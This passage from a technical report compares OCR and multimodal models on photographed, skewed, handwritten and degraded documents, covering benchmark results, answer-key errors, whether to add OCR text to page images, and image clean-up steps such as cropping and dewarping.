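All three PaddleOCR-VL versions have 0.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so model size can't explain the differences in their scores. From the first version to 1.5, the score on skewed photographs rose by 14.2 points, from 77.47 to 91.66, while the score on scans rose by only 1.3. A general improvement in reading would have raised the scan score more, so something in version 1.5 made it handle skewed pages better.

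Training on distorted pages is the obvious explanation for the gain, but Cai, Zou and colleagues point out in *TeleOCR* (2026) that version 1.5 also began to outline each region with several points rather than a rectangle. Such an outline can follow a tilted paragraph, which alone could account for much of the gain. Separating the two effects would require testing a version with the new outlines and the old training data.

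TeleOCR, a 1.2-billion-parameter model from China Telecom, combines the same two ideas. China Telecom made two million synthetic samples by bending flat pages with software. It trained the model to predict how each page had been bent and to outline the page's regions with points, with more points at creases and corners.

Cai and colleagues tested TeleOCR on Wild-OmniDocBench, another set of OmniDocBench pages that a different team printed, deformed and photographed. TeleOCR scored 88.53, followed by OvisOCR2 at 87.91, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 at 87.36, MinerU2.5-Pro at 87.33 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 at 84.64. Cai and colleagues built TeleOCR, so they have the same conflict of interest as the Baidu team. Their results for PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 and MinerU2.5-Pro, which they didn't build, are more informative. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 led MinerU2.5-Pro by 4.2 points on Baidu's own benchmark, but by only 0.03 points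 here.

### PureDocBench and unfamiliar pages

The tests described so far all reuse OmniDocBench pages, which developers have known for years and may have tuned their models to. PureDocBench instead uses new documents written by language models in 66 categories, such as medical bills, contracts, shipping papers and dashboards. The answer key comes from each page's source code. The recaptured version contains photographs of prints, photocopies and screens, as well as screenshots that had gone through social media compression.

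| System | Type | Clean | Software damage | Recaptured | Loss from clean to recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | general | 79.97 | 79.11 | 75.73 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | general | 82.99 | 72.94 | 75.27 | 7.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | general | 83.04 | 81.03 | 74.99 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | general | 80.45 | 78.86 | 73.59 | 6.9 |
| WeVisDoc-4B | specialised | 79.59 | 77.99 | 69.14 | 10.5 |
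| TeleOCR | specialised | 87.16 | 79.40 | 69.08 | 18.1 |
| OvisOCR2 | specialised | 81.53 | 77.29 | 66.49 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | general | 73.87 | 73.34 | 65.45 | 8.4 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | specialised | 75.87 | 71.77 | 62.56 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | general | 74.15 | 71.73 | 61.59 | 12.6 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | specialised | 64.46 | 59.29 | 54.24 | 10.2 |

TeleOCR leads by four points on clean pages, but the top four models on recaptured pages are all general ones. Across all 58 models, recapture lowered scores by an average of 9.3 points for general models, 13.0 for specialised models that write out the whole page, and 14.2 for those that work in stages. Du and colleagues' finding therefore still holds for 2026 models, and this time the difference doesn't depend on a single system.

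This result also suggests that training on distorted pages doesn't fully explain how well a model reads them. TeleOCR was trained for bent and tilted paper, but it still lost 18 points, more than the average staged model did. Such training probably helps most with the kinds of distortion and page layout it covers.

PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, in the last row, has the most surprising result. It scored 93 on the Baidu benchmark but 54 here, and because it scored only 64 on clean pages, photography explains a small part of the gap. Its text distance on clean pages was 0.432, although its table score was a respectable 82.7. The model may be weak on unfamiliar layouts. There may also have been a problem with the settings, because Cai and colleagues report a clean score of 73.01 for version 1.5 on the same benchmark, and version 1.6 beats 1.5 everywhere else. Anyone considering the model should test it on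 fifty of their own pages before relying on either score.

The two papers' scores for TeleOCR on PureDocBench differ by up to 1.9 points, so a lead of one or two points in any of these tables is not a reason to choose a model.

The PureDocBench team kept its illegible images, unlike the Baidu team. Two people examined the suspect ones at full resolution and found 83, or 5.6% of the recaptured set, whose text they couldn't reliably verify. Most were very long pages squeezed into one picture. Leaving these images out raised scores by 2.3 points on average, so they accounted for roughly a fifth of the average loss. No model moved more than two places in the ranking. For long receipts and web pages, taking several overlapping photographs will probably help more than changing the model.

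The errors are often small and plausible. Gemini 3.1 Pro read revenue growth of +11% as 112% on an unevenly lit dashboard, though the figure was clearly readable. GLM-OCR wrote the postcode 65926 as 65262. On a compressed screenshot, a price range of $99–499 became $39–99. A model's rank on PureDocBench is therefore weak evidence of how it handles critical fields.

### Handwriting, receipts and forms

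The ranking of specialised and general models reverses most clearly on handwriting. *WILDHANDBENCH* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 handwritten documents, including letters, class notes, medical records and historical registers. Two-thirds are in simplified Chinese and most of the rest are in English. It uses the same scoring formula as the Baidu benchmark.

| Reader | Overall | Text distance (lower is better) | Tables | Formulas |
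|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.09 | 30.1% | 74.8 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.85 | 24.3% | 60.4 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.25 | 27.1% | 53.6 | 78.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 67.81 | 26.1% | 59.0 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.70 | 53.3% | 52.3 | 74.1 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 54.21 | 41.5% | 52.4 | 51.8 |

The top six of the 18 models are all general-purpose, and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 is the highest-ranked specialised model. Models that score above 90 on printed pages do not score as high on handwriting.

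On plain text, the best model appears to beat people who read each page once without help. But these readers wrote question marks for characters they couldn't make out, and edit distance counts a question mark as an error just like a wrong guess. On a clinical note, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced acute mesenteric lymphadenitis and acute enteritis with diverticulitis and polyps of the colon. It also named two drugs, one with a dose, where the doctor had written only an instruction to continue the oral medication. The person reading the same note left question marks in most of these places.

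Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many errors come from the language prior. They counted an error as prior-driven if a separate language model assigned the wrong text a higher probability than the correct text. By this measure, 63% to 91% of the models' errors were prior-driven, compared with 49% of people's. Most of the difference comes from formulas and tables. On plain text, the share is 67% for people, 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% for PaddleOCR-VL-1.6. People guess likely words too, so the share of prior-driven errors doesn't show how carefully a person or model reads.

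For other types of document, *CC-OCR v2* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed breakdown. It tests 17 general models on 7,093 samples from ten types of document. Because 91.5% of the images are clear, the benchmark is more useful for choosing a model by document type than by image quality. Alibaba's Qwen models ranked highest, and several of the researchers work on them.

| Model | Transcription | Extracting fields | Locating text | Receipts | Forms | Handwriting |
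|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 92.9 | 68.5 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 80.3 | 68.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 92.5 | 63.8 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 69.4 | 37.1 | 58.1 | 66.9 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.9 | 62.6 | 47.1 | 61.8 | 68.3 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 63.5 | 41.2 | 53.7 | 68.9 | 63.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.9 | 67.1 | 2.6 | 42.5 | 52.3 | 67.3 |

The first three score columns are for individual tasks, and the last three are for types of document, with all tasks combined. Claude Opus 4.8 scores very low on receipts, probably because it is so weak at locating text, which means giving the coordinates of a box around it. It is almost level with Qwen3.7-Plus at extracting fields such as dates and totals. For someone who only needs the values from a receipt, the extraction column is the better guide, and the leaders there are close together. The location column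 also matters if a reviewer needs to see where each value came from.

The ranking of models also depends on the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average score, 94.4, for transcription in 32 languages, while Arabic was hard for most models. Stamps and smears over the text noticeably reduced Claude Opus 4.8's performance but affected Qwen3.7-Plus much less.

### Errors in the answer keys

A benchmark can also mark a correct transcript as wrong. *PureDocBench* reports mistakes in the answer key of OmniDocBench 1.5, including words that are not on the page, missing words, broken table structures and uncorrected OCR errors. It gives examples but no count, so the effect on scores is unknown. The Baidu benchmark uses the same key without changes, and *DocPTBench* takes its parsing answers from an earlier OmniDocBench release, so both can inherit such mistakes.

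Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key matter little for most comparisons, because a wrong answer in the key lowers every model's score. They matter more among the top models, whose scores are close. On OmniDocBench 1.6, TeleOCR scores 96.87, OvisOCR2 96.58 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 96.33. Differences this small could come from mistakes in the key, or from models that have learned to match its conventions. Cai and colleagues attribute most of TeleOCR's remaining formula errors to disagreement with the key about where one formula ends and the next begins, rather than to misread symbols.

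Peng and colleagues checked the answer key for errors using a method other testers can copy. When several leading models agreed with one another but not with the key, a person inspected the item, and the team removed it if the key was inconsistent. The inspection is essential because models have learned many of the same language patterns, so they can all "correct" an odd spelling in the same way. Automatic removal would delete the items that expose these silent misreadings.

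A reliable answer key is harder to write for handwriting. For *WILDHANDBENCH*, three models transcribed each page first, and the annotators could see the results. The annotators also consulted the writers' own transcripts where available, and a second person checked every answer, but a plausible model error could still have influenced some answers. The team masked characters that nobody could identify, which makes the scoring fair but again removes the places where a model should admit it can't read the text.

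### A choice guide

The table suggests where to start, given the results above and those from the Uruguayan archive. It lists models to test rather than winners.

| Documents | Models to test first | What to check most carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Flat scans of printed reports, papers and tables | TeleOCR, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, MinerU2.5-Pro | Layouts unlike those in academic papers and books |
| Phone photographs of printed pages | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3-Flash | Single changed digits, missing lines |
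| Receipts, invoices and forms | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 | Correct values in the wrong field |
| Handwriting | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K3 | Invented words, above all in medical notes |
| Old typescript and microfilm | Qwen 3.6 with reasoning off | Names, skipped passages |
| Serial numbers and codes on flat scans | A conventional pipeline and a general model | Look-alike characters |

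If staff scan the documents, a small specialised model is usually enough. If customers photograph them, the leading general models are a better choice, because consistency matters more than the best score. A conventional pipeline should receive tilted photographs only after another program has straightened them.

For old typescript, the Uruguayan results are a better guide than any of the recapture benchmarks. For an unusual old typeface, a conventional recogniser such as Kraken, trained on similar books, is also worth testing.

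**Privacy.** Some documents can't be sent to an outside company, which rules out Gemini, Claude and other models that run only on a provider's servers. A model that runs locally needs about two bytes of memory per parameter at the usual precision, plus working space. The parameters alone take roughly 2 gigabytes for PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 or TeleOCR, 18 for Qwen3.5-9B and 470 for Qwen3-VL-235B. The first three models fit on a single graphics card. On recaptured PureDocBench pages, TeleOCR scored 69.1 and Qwen3.5-9B 65.5, against 75.7 for the best hosted model, so local models are somewhat less accurate on photographs. The gap is larger for handwriting, where the best specialised model is almost 18 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi K3's weights are public, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a large server cluster.

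The cost of using a model includes both the price per page and the cost of correcting its errors. If a model costs one cent more per page and saves one correction in every 50 pages, it pays for itself once a correction costs more than 50 cents. A correction that takes a few minutes of staff time nearly always costs more than that. The cheaper model is the better choice when errors do little harm, as in a search index over millions of clean scans.

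An organisation with a mixed collection can send flat printed scans to a small local model and keep a more expensive one for photographs and handwriting, provided that it can sort the pages reliably and tests each model separately on the type of page it will handle.

A newer version of a model is not always better. On PureDocBench's recaptured pages, Qwen3.5-27B scored 65.9, Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.2, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 73.6. An organisation should record the exact version it tested, keep the test pages, and rerun them on a new version before upgrading.

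## Answering questions from degraded pages

People often send a model a scan or photograph to get an answer, such as a receipt's total or a contract's end date, rather than a transcript. An answer usually depends on a small part of the page, so a model can misread half the small print on an invoice and still get the due date right. Transcription scores are therefore only a rough guide to how well a model answers questions.

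Answers are also harder to check than transcripts. A reader can compare a transcript with the page line by line, but a calculated answer may not appear on the page.

### A receipt with one wrong digit

Suppose the bottom of a receipt has torn off and an employee asks a model for the total. The 3 in the first line is smudged, and the model reads it as an 8.

| Item | Unit price | Quantity on the receipt | Correct amount | Quantity as read | Resulting amount |
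|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer paper | €6.40 | 3 | €19.20 | 8 | €51.20 |
| Toner | €48.00 | 1 | €48.00 | 1 | €48.00 |
| Pens | €2.75 | 2 | €5.50 | 2 | €5.50 |
| Total | | | €72.70 | | €104.70 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the model misread a smudged digit, so the total is €32 too high. If the company requires a manager's approval for purchases over €100, the model will also answer "yes" when asked whether this one needs approval, and nothing in that answer shows that it depends on a smudged digit.

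The same misreading would not change the answers to some questions. For example, toner would still have the highest unit price. The total is more likely to be wrong because it depends on six values. If the model reads each value correctly 98% of the time and errors are independent, all six are right with probability $0.98^6 \approx 0.89$, so about one total in nine is wrong, compared with one in 50 answers about a single price.

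Asking the model to list the quantities and prices before it gives the total helps, because a person can then compare the six values with the image and a spreadsheet can do the sum. If the receipt also prints an amount for each line, checking it will expose a misreading, since 8 × €6.40 does not equal the printed €19.20.

Real systems make related errors. *From Recognition to Reasoning* found that when a receipt's total was missing from the image, models tried to add up the items and sometimes got the sum wrong. *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) describes an OCR step that read the length "x+1" on a diagram as "x1". The solver took the OCR output as given, so it worked on a different problem from the one on the page.

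### WildDoc

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built *WildDoc* to measure how much ordinary photography affects such answers. They took documents and questions from the existing benchmarks DocVQA (mostly scanned forms and letters), ChartQA (charts) and TableVQA-Bench (tables). They printed each document and photographed it four times, varying the surroundings, lighting, camera angle, folds in the paper, and effects such as shadow and blur. This produced more than 12,000 photographs.

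Inspectors had any photograph retaken if it did not show the answer. On 1,000 of the DocVQA questions, people got 97.2% right from the photographs and 98.1% from the original scans. The photographs therefore kept nearly all the information, and a drop larger than this in a model's score reflects how well the model reads them.

For the DocVQA questions, the score is answer similarity, which papers call ANLS. If $d$ is the edit distance between the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the length of the longer, the score for one question is

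$$s = \begin{cases} 1-d & \text{if } d < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a question has several accepted answers, the model's answer is scored against the closest one. The measure gives partial credit to answers with small spelling differences, but also to wrong numbers. If the correct answer is €1,250 and the model answers €1,280, one character in six is wrong and the score is 0.83. For charts and tables, WildDoc instead uses accuracy, which requires a match with an accepted answer.

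The consistency score is stricter because a question counts only if the model answers it correctly from all four photographs. Wang and colleagues recommend it for comparing models. It is also closer to what a company needs when it can't control how customers take their pictures.

Every model they tested did worse on the photographs. The table shows five of the strongest or best known.

| Model | Documents: original | Documents: photo | Charts: original | Charts: photo | Tables: original | Tables: photo | Average consistency |
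|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 96.9 | 77.3 | 89.1 | 79.5 | 82.6 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.5 | 80.3 | 89.5 | 66.5 | 83.2 | 64.8 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.4 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 30.6 | 80.0 | 67.3 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 63.2 | 86.7 | 30.3 | 75.7 | 54.4 | 29.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 54.3 | 90.8 | 37.1 | 82.1 | 45.1 | 25.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored about the same on the original DocVQA scans but 26 points apart on the photographs, so a score on clean scans is a poor guide to which model to use for phone pictures. Bent and wrinkled paper lowered scores the most, by about 34 points for GPT-4o and about 21 for Qwen. Photographs of screens lowered both models' scores by less than 10 points.

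These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *DocIntent* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about repairing images, also tested newer models on unrepaired WildDoc images.

| Model | Documents | Charts | Tables | Average | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.8 | 66.7 | 89.5 | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 82.7 | 62.3 | 84.6 | 76.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.4 | 62.5 | 81.5 | 76.1 | 63.0 |
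| Qwen3.6-27B | 82.9 | 60.3 | 77.8 | 73.7 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.4 | 50.0 | 59.1 | 57.5 | 30.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.6 on clean DocVQA pages, so photographing the documents lowered its score by only about 3 points, compared with 11 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Progress elsewhere was uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.6's low score may be partly due to image size, because the model is subject to Anthropic's smaller image limits. The chart scores in the two tables may not be fully comparable, since Doubao's older version scored 79.5 in the first test and its successor only 62.3 in the second.

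The gap between accuracy and consistency also shows whether another photograph would help. On tables, 10.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were wrong, and 21.2% of questions had a wrong answer for at least one of their four photographs. Those questions therefore failed on an average of about $4 \times 0.105 / 0.212 \approx 2$ photographs. For charts, the average was 3.3. Retaking the photograph should often fix a wrong answer about a table, but most chart errors probably come from the chart or the question itself.

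### OCR-Robust and the worst kind of damage

WildDoc's photographs mix several kinds of damage, whereas Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) used software to add one kind at a time in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*. Their benchmark, OCR-Robust, has 482 questions about documents, receipts, street signs, handwriting, screenshots and written mathematics problems, and 330 about charts, geometry diagrams and tables. Most of the 812 questions require some reasoning. They tested 18 systems, including two that pair an OCR model with a language model.

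The researchers first tried 18 kinds of damage on six models. Lower brightness, lower contrast and moiré each cost about 4% to 6% of the models' accuracy on average, while a blur like that of textured glass cost 45%. They excluded pixelation, which made many characters unrecognisable, and chose five types that lowered scores and separated the models well:

- glass blur
- motion blur
- elastic deformation, which bends the text
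- colour shift, which moves the red, green and blue parts of the image a few pixels apart
- snow, which scatters semi-transparent flakes over the page

Each has three strengths, for a total of 15 conditions. If $A_{\text{clean}}$ is a model's accuracy on the clean images and $A_i$ its accuracy under condition $i$, then

$$\text{average retention} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} \min\!\left(\frac{A_i}{A_{\text{clean}}},\,1\right), \qquad \text{worst-case retention} = \frac{\min_i A_i}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

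A worst-case retention of 0.8 means that the model kept 80% of its clean accuracy under the condition that hurt it most.

Averaged over the 18 systems, worst-case retention was 0.826 for documents and scene text but only 0.676 for charts, diagrams and tables. Average retention was closer, at about 0.94 and 0.91, so most conditions harmed both groups similarly and a few were far worse for charts, diagrams and tables. Colour shift was one of the main causes, and at its highest strength several models lost over 40% of their clean accuracy on this second group. These images depend on thin lines, small labels and sometimes colour, and they have few full sentences from which a model could infer a damaged word.

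Models with similar accuracy on clean images can differ on degraded ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both correctly answered about 72% of questions about clean charts, diagrams and tables. In each model's worst condition, accuracy fell to 51% for GPT-5.2 and 62% for Gemini.

The damage is synthetic, and Cheng and colleagues say they did not aim to simulate real-world degradation. Because they chose the five types partly for how much they lowered scores, the results do not predict accuracy on an ordinary batch of scans. Real pages also combine several faults. In a small trial with GPT-5.1, pixelation and snow together lowered the score by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects, although other pairs lowered it by less than the sum.

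GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions from the question text alone, often because the text contained all the necessary numbers. Image damage can't affect those answers, so the retention figures are slightly too high.

### Reasoning modes and step-by-step prompts

In OCR-Robust, Cheng and colleagues used a standard prompt to request only the answer. They also tried a prompt that let three models reason step by step first, and they tested "thinking" models, which have learned to reason this way without being prompted. The table gives results for charts, diagrams and tables. The last column is the product of the previous two.

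| Model and setting | Clean accuracy | Worst-case retention | Accuracy in the worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, answer only | 49.4% | 0.632 | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, step by step | 76.1% | 0.594 | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.2% | 0.624 | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5% | 0.860 | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking mode | 69.7% | 0.870 | 61% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy in its worst condition from 31% to 45%, but thinking mode made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. Cheng and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompts raise accuracy on clean images without reliably preventing worst-case failures. That is true of retention, which is a ratio, but someone with a bad image cares more about how many answers are right.

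Reasoning improves the steps after reading. It can prevent errors in adding up a column, but it can't restore a lost digit unless the model can infer it from something else on the page, such as a line amount. This may be why Qwen gained so much from reasoning on clean images but still lost about 40% of its accuracy in the worst condition. Reasoning can also hurt transcription. Qwen 3.6 recovered far fewer names from the Uruguayan archive with reasoning on, so the setting should depend on the task.

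### Reading the image or reading a transcript

A question-answering system can give a multimodal model the image and the question and have it answer directly, or it can transcribe the page with OCR and have a language model answer from the text alone. The second design produces a transcript that people can search and correct, but the language model can't check the image when a word looks wrong, and the transcript may not preserve the position of each value on the page.

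OCR-Robust tested both designs with Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode, using PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 for the transcripts. In *DISCO*, Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues (2026) compared the designs on other documents with older models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted an answer as right if the correct text appeared anywhere in the output.

| Questions about | Source | Image directly | OCR text only |
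|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, receipts and scene text | OCR-Robust, clean images | 79.1% | 65.2% |
| Charts, diagrams and tables | OCR-Robust, clean images | 69.7% | 48.8% |
| Single-page forms and letters | DISCO | 90.8% | 87.6% |
| Infographics | DISCO | 78.5% | 75.4% |
| Multi-page documents | DISCO | 49.8% | 56.2% |

Direct reading scored higher on everything except multi-page documents, and its lead grew when the pages were degraded. On the first group of questions, the gap between the two Gemini systems was 14 points on clean images and 22 points when comparing each system's score under the condition where it did worst. OCR-Robust used only one OCR model, so a better transcript might narrow the gap.

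The quality of the OCR step can matter more than the language model that follows it. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* describes a document question-answering competition entry that replaced Tesseract with a multimodal model to transcribe each page. The reasoning part stayed the same, but 89.6% of the answers changed and the joint score for answers and evidence rose fivefold.

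The two designs also fail on different questions. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026) found that inputs with images beat text alone on two document collections, but in about 19% to 25% of cases, one type of input led to a right answer and another to a wrong one. Text was cheaper and faster. A simple program that chose the input based on the question's wording scored 2.0 to 2.7 points higher than always using text, and its median response time was 30% shorter than with images alone. The OCR software was not the best available, so transcription errors may explain some of the text's deficit.

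### Adding OCR text to the image

Giving the model both inputs seems sensible because they fail on different questions, but the results depend heavily on the model and the document.

Adding OCR text to page images helps most with small models and long documents. Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Found but Not Read*, gave Qwen3-VL-2B sixteen page images at a time, almost always including the pages with the answer. When they added the most relevant OCR passages from the same pages, accuracy rose from 35% to 51% on questions that needed one passage, and from 15% to 29% on questions that needed two. When they used the exact text of the digital file instead of OCR output, accuracy on the one-passage questions reached 69%.

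The model's main difficulty was finding the passage rather than reading it. When Xia and colleagues added image crops of the same passages to the full pages, instead of OCR text, they got about 90% of the benefit that the text had given. The crops had the same resolution as the pages, so they added no detail and only saved the model from having to search. Drawing red boxes around the passages on the full pages gave no benefit.

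These were clean digital pages, and the advantage shrank as models grew. With exact text, the gain on one-passage questions was 36 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 23 for the 8-billion-parameter one. On another benchmark, added text raised accuracy by 8.5 points when the answer was in running text but lowered it by 4.6 points when the answer was in a chart or figure, because a flat transcript loses a chart's structure.

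In *Loud and Clear*, Jo, Jang and Mo (2026) found smaller gains from combining page images with OCR text when the model received only the correct pages. On one benchmark, accuracy was 80.0% with page images, 54.0% with OCR text of the relevant regions, and 82.9% with both. On a second, using both added less than a point over images alone. Increasing the resolution of the page images from about 1,000 to 32,000 vision tokens per question helped more, raising accuracy on the first benchmark by 15 points.

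Strong models may gain nothing from OCR text supplied with the image. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OCR or Not?*, found that powerful models extracted information from business documents about as well from the image alone as with added OCR text. In *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), OCR text improved neither of the two models tested, even though the prompt described the image as the primary source. The paper's likely explanation is that the text was a noisier copy of what the models could already read, and that they relied on it too much.

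In *The Legal OCR Trust Gap* (ICML 2026), Mahfouz asked two small models 217 questions about commercial contracts, with and without OCR text, and separated the gains from the losses.

| Model | Right from the image alone | Wrong answers the text rescued | Right answers the text spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 129 of 217 | 34 of 88 (39%) | 11 of 129 (9%) | +10.6 points |
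| InternVL3-8B | 66 of 217 | 71 of 151 (47%) | 5 of 66 (8%) | +30.4 points |

Some of this pattern is inevitable, because only right answers can get worse and only wrong ones can improve. The sizes of the changes are still informative, and the right answers that got worse are a real loss that can't be seen in the net figure.

Mahfouz also changed three characters in numerical clauses of the OCR text. The altered text produced almost the same gains as the correct text, so the models did not become more cautious when the text contradicted the image. On scanned forms, even clean OCR text lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. On Korean court documents, adding Korean text made Qwen answer mostly in English.

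### When to supply both

Three numbers determine whether added text helps. Let $a$ be the share of questions the model answers correctly from the image alone, $r$ the share of its wrong answers that the text rescues, and $h$ the share of its right answers that the text spoils. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h,$$

which is positive only when

$$a < \frac{r}{r+h}.$$

With the contract results, the break-even point is 82% for Qwen and 86% for InternVL3. If a model answered 95% of questions correctly without the text and had Qwen's rates, the text would lower its accuracy by about 6 points. A stronger model would probably be harder to mislead, but it would also have few wrong answers for the text to correct.

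Degraded pages make this trade-off worse. OCR errors lower $r$ and raise $h$, and they tend to occur where the image is also hard to read, which is where the model most needs the text. Even on clean pages, Xia and colleagues' OCR text gave only about half the benefit of exact text.

For a single photographed page and a strong model, the best starting point is the image alone, at the highest resolution the service accepts. The same applies to charts, diagrams and forms. Adding OCR text makes more sense for long, text-heavy documents, for small models that run locally, and where OCR has proved accurate on similar pages. The added text should include only the relevant passages, and the page image should stay in the input. A crop of the relevant region is a good alternative to added text because it helps the model find the passage without introducing a transcription that may be wrong.

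An organisation can measure $r$ and $h$ by asking each of roughly 200 questions about its own documents twice, once with the text and once without. It should count rescued and spoiled answers separately and look closely at spoiled answers that involve critical fields, because one spoiled account number may outweigh ten rescued descriptions.

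## Improving the image before the model reads it

Software can make the detail left in an image easier to read, but recovering lost detail requires the original document or a better file. The safest order is therefore to look for a better source first, then use operations that only select or move pixels, and leave operations that redraw letters until last.

| Step | Damage it addresses | What can go wrong |
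|---|---|---|
| Get the original file | Compression, downscaling, lost greyscale | Very little |
| Rescan or rephotograph | Blur, glare, shadow, moiré, low resolution | Faded ink stays faded |
| Crop, then enlarge if needed | Shrinking by the model's service | Lost labels and column headings |
| Rotate and flatten | Tilt, perspective, curved pages | Slight blur, wavy lines |
| Even out the lighting | Shadows, dim corners | Stronger noise |
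| Sharpen, denoise or threshold | Mild blur, speckle | Lost dots and thin strokes |
| Restore with a learned model | Heavy blur, very small text | Sharp but wrong characters |

A new scan should be in greyscale or colour, at 300 dpi for normal type and 600 dpi for small print. A black sheet behind thin paper reduces show-through from the other side. In a new photograph, the page should fill the frame and lie parallel to the phone, with light from the side to avoid glare. For text on a screen, a screenshot is better than a photograph.

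### Cropping before the upload

A sharper scan helps little if the service shrinks it, as Claude's standard tier does with a whole A4 page. Cropping avoids this. For example, a totals box on an invoice might measure about 10 by 7 centimetres, or 1,200 by 800 pixels at 300 dpi. It needs 43 × 29 = 1,247 patches, which is within that tier's limit of 1,568, so the service leaves it at full size.

| What the clerk sends | What the model receives (pixels) | Height of a 6-point capital |
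|---|---|---|
| Whole page | 924 × 1,307 | 7 pixels |
| Box cropped from the original scan | 1,200 × 800 | 18 pixels |
| Box cropped from the shrunken page | 447 × 298 | 7 pixels |
| The same small crop, enlarged | 1,200 × 800 | 18 pixels, with the detail of 7 |

The second and fourth images are the same size, but only the second contains the original strokes. Enlarging the small crop adds no detail, but it can still help a small model, as Shi's test with Qwen3-VL-8B showed, because each letter then gets more vision tokens. The crop should include the field's label, its column heading and any unit, since a number alone may be ambiguous.

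Claude can read a whole page at 300 dpi on its high-resolution tier if the page is split into three full-width strips with a centimetre of overlap. The standard tier needs about ten pieces, and some of the cuts go through lines of text, so cropping only the regions that matter works better there.

### Straightening and flattening

Turning an image by 90 or 180 degrees loses nothing. Correcting a slight tilt blurs the text a little, because the new pixels fall between the old ones and the software has to average the old values. If a flat sheet was photographed at an angle, its four corners are enough to calculate how to correct the perspective.

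A curved or crumpled page needs dewarping, which estimates where each point of the flat page appears in the photograph. If $I$ is the photograph and $J$ the flattened page, then

$$J(x,y) = I\big(u(x,y),\,v(x,y)\big),$$

where $u$ and $v$ give the position from which to copy each pixel. A neural network usually predicts this map. It can get the map wrong, but it copies strokes rather than drawing them, so its mistakes tend to be visible as wavy or cut-off lines.

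Flattening matters most for two-stage systems, since the rectangular boxes they draw before reading fit curved paragraphs badly. When Cai and colleagues flattened the photographed pages of Wild-OmniDocBench and changed nothing else, two-stage systems improved "substantially". The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the TeleOCR paper gives no figures for it and the model used to flatten the pages was Cai's own earlier work. Some benefit is plausible, since flattening also helped in Du and colleagues' test. A general model that already copes with skew, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the Baidu test, probably has less to gain.

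### Lighting, sharpening and other clean-up

Shadow removal can be as simple as dividing each pixel by the brightness of the paper around it and scaling the result so that paper becomes white (255). Ink at grey level 50 on shaded paper at 100 and ink at 120 on bright paper at 240 then both become about 128. The division amplifies noise in dark areas, and it cannot recover text where glare has turned both ink and paper pure white.

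Making a page look cleaner can make it harder for a model to read. In *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026), sharpening helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one collection of manuscripts, but most other operations made its transcripts worse. Denoising and thresholding may remove the small dots that distinguish Arabic letters, and could presumably remove decimal points too.

Removing stamps has mixed results too. *A Multi-Stage Framework for Kuzushiji Character Recognition in Japanese Historical Documents* (2026) describes a program that finds strongly red pixels, deletes them and fills the gaps from their surroundings. The character error rate rose from 11.59% to 11.98% on one set of pages in cursive Japanese script and fell from 15.29% to 13.67% on another. Testing such a step on a few dozen pages can show whether it helps before anyone applies it to a whole collection.

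### DocIntent

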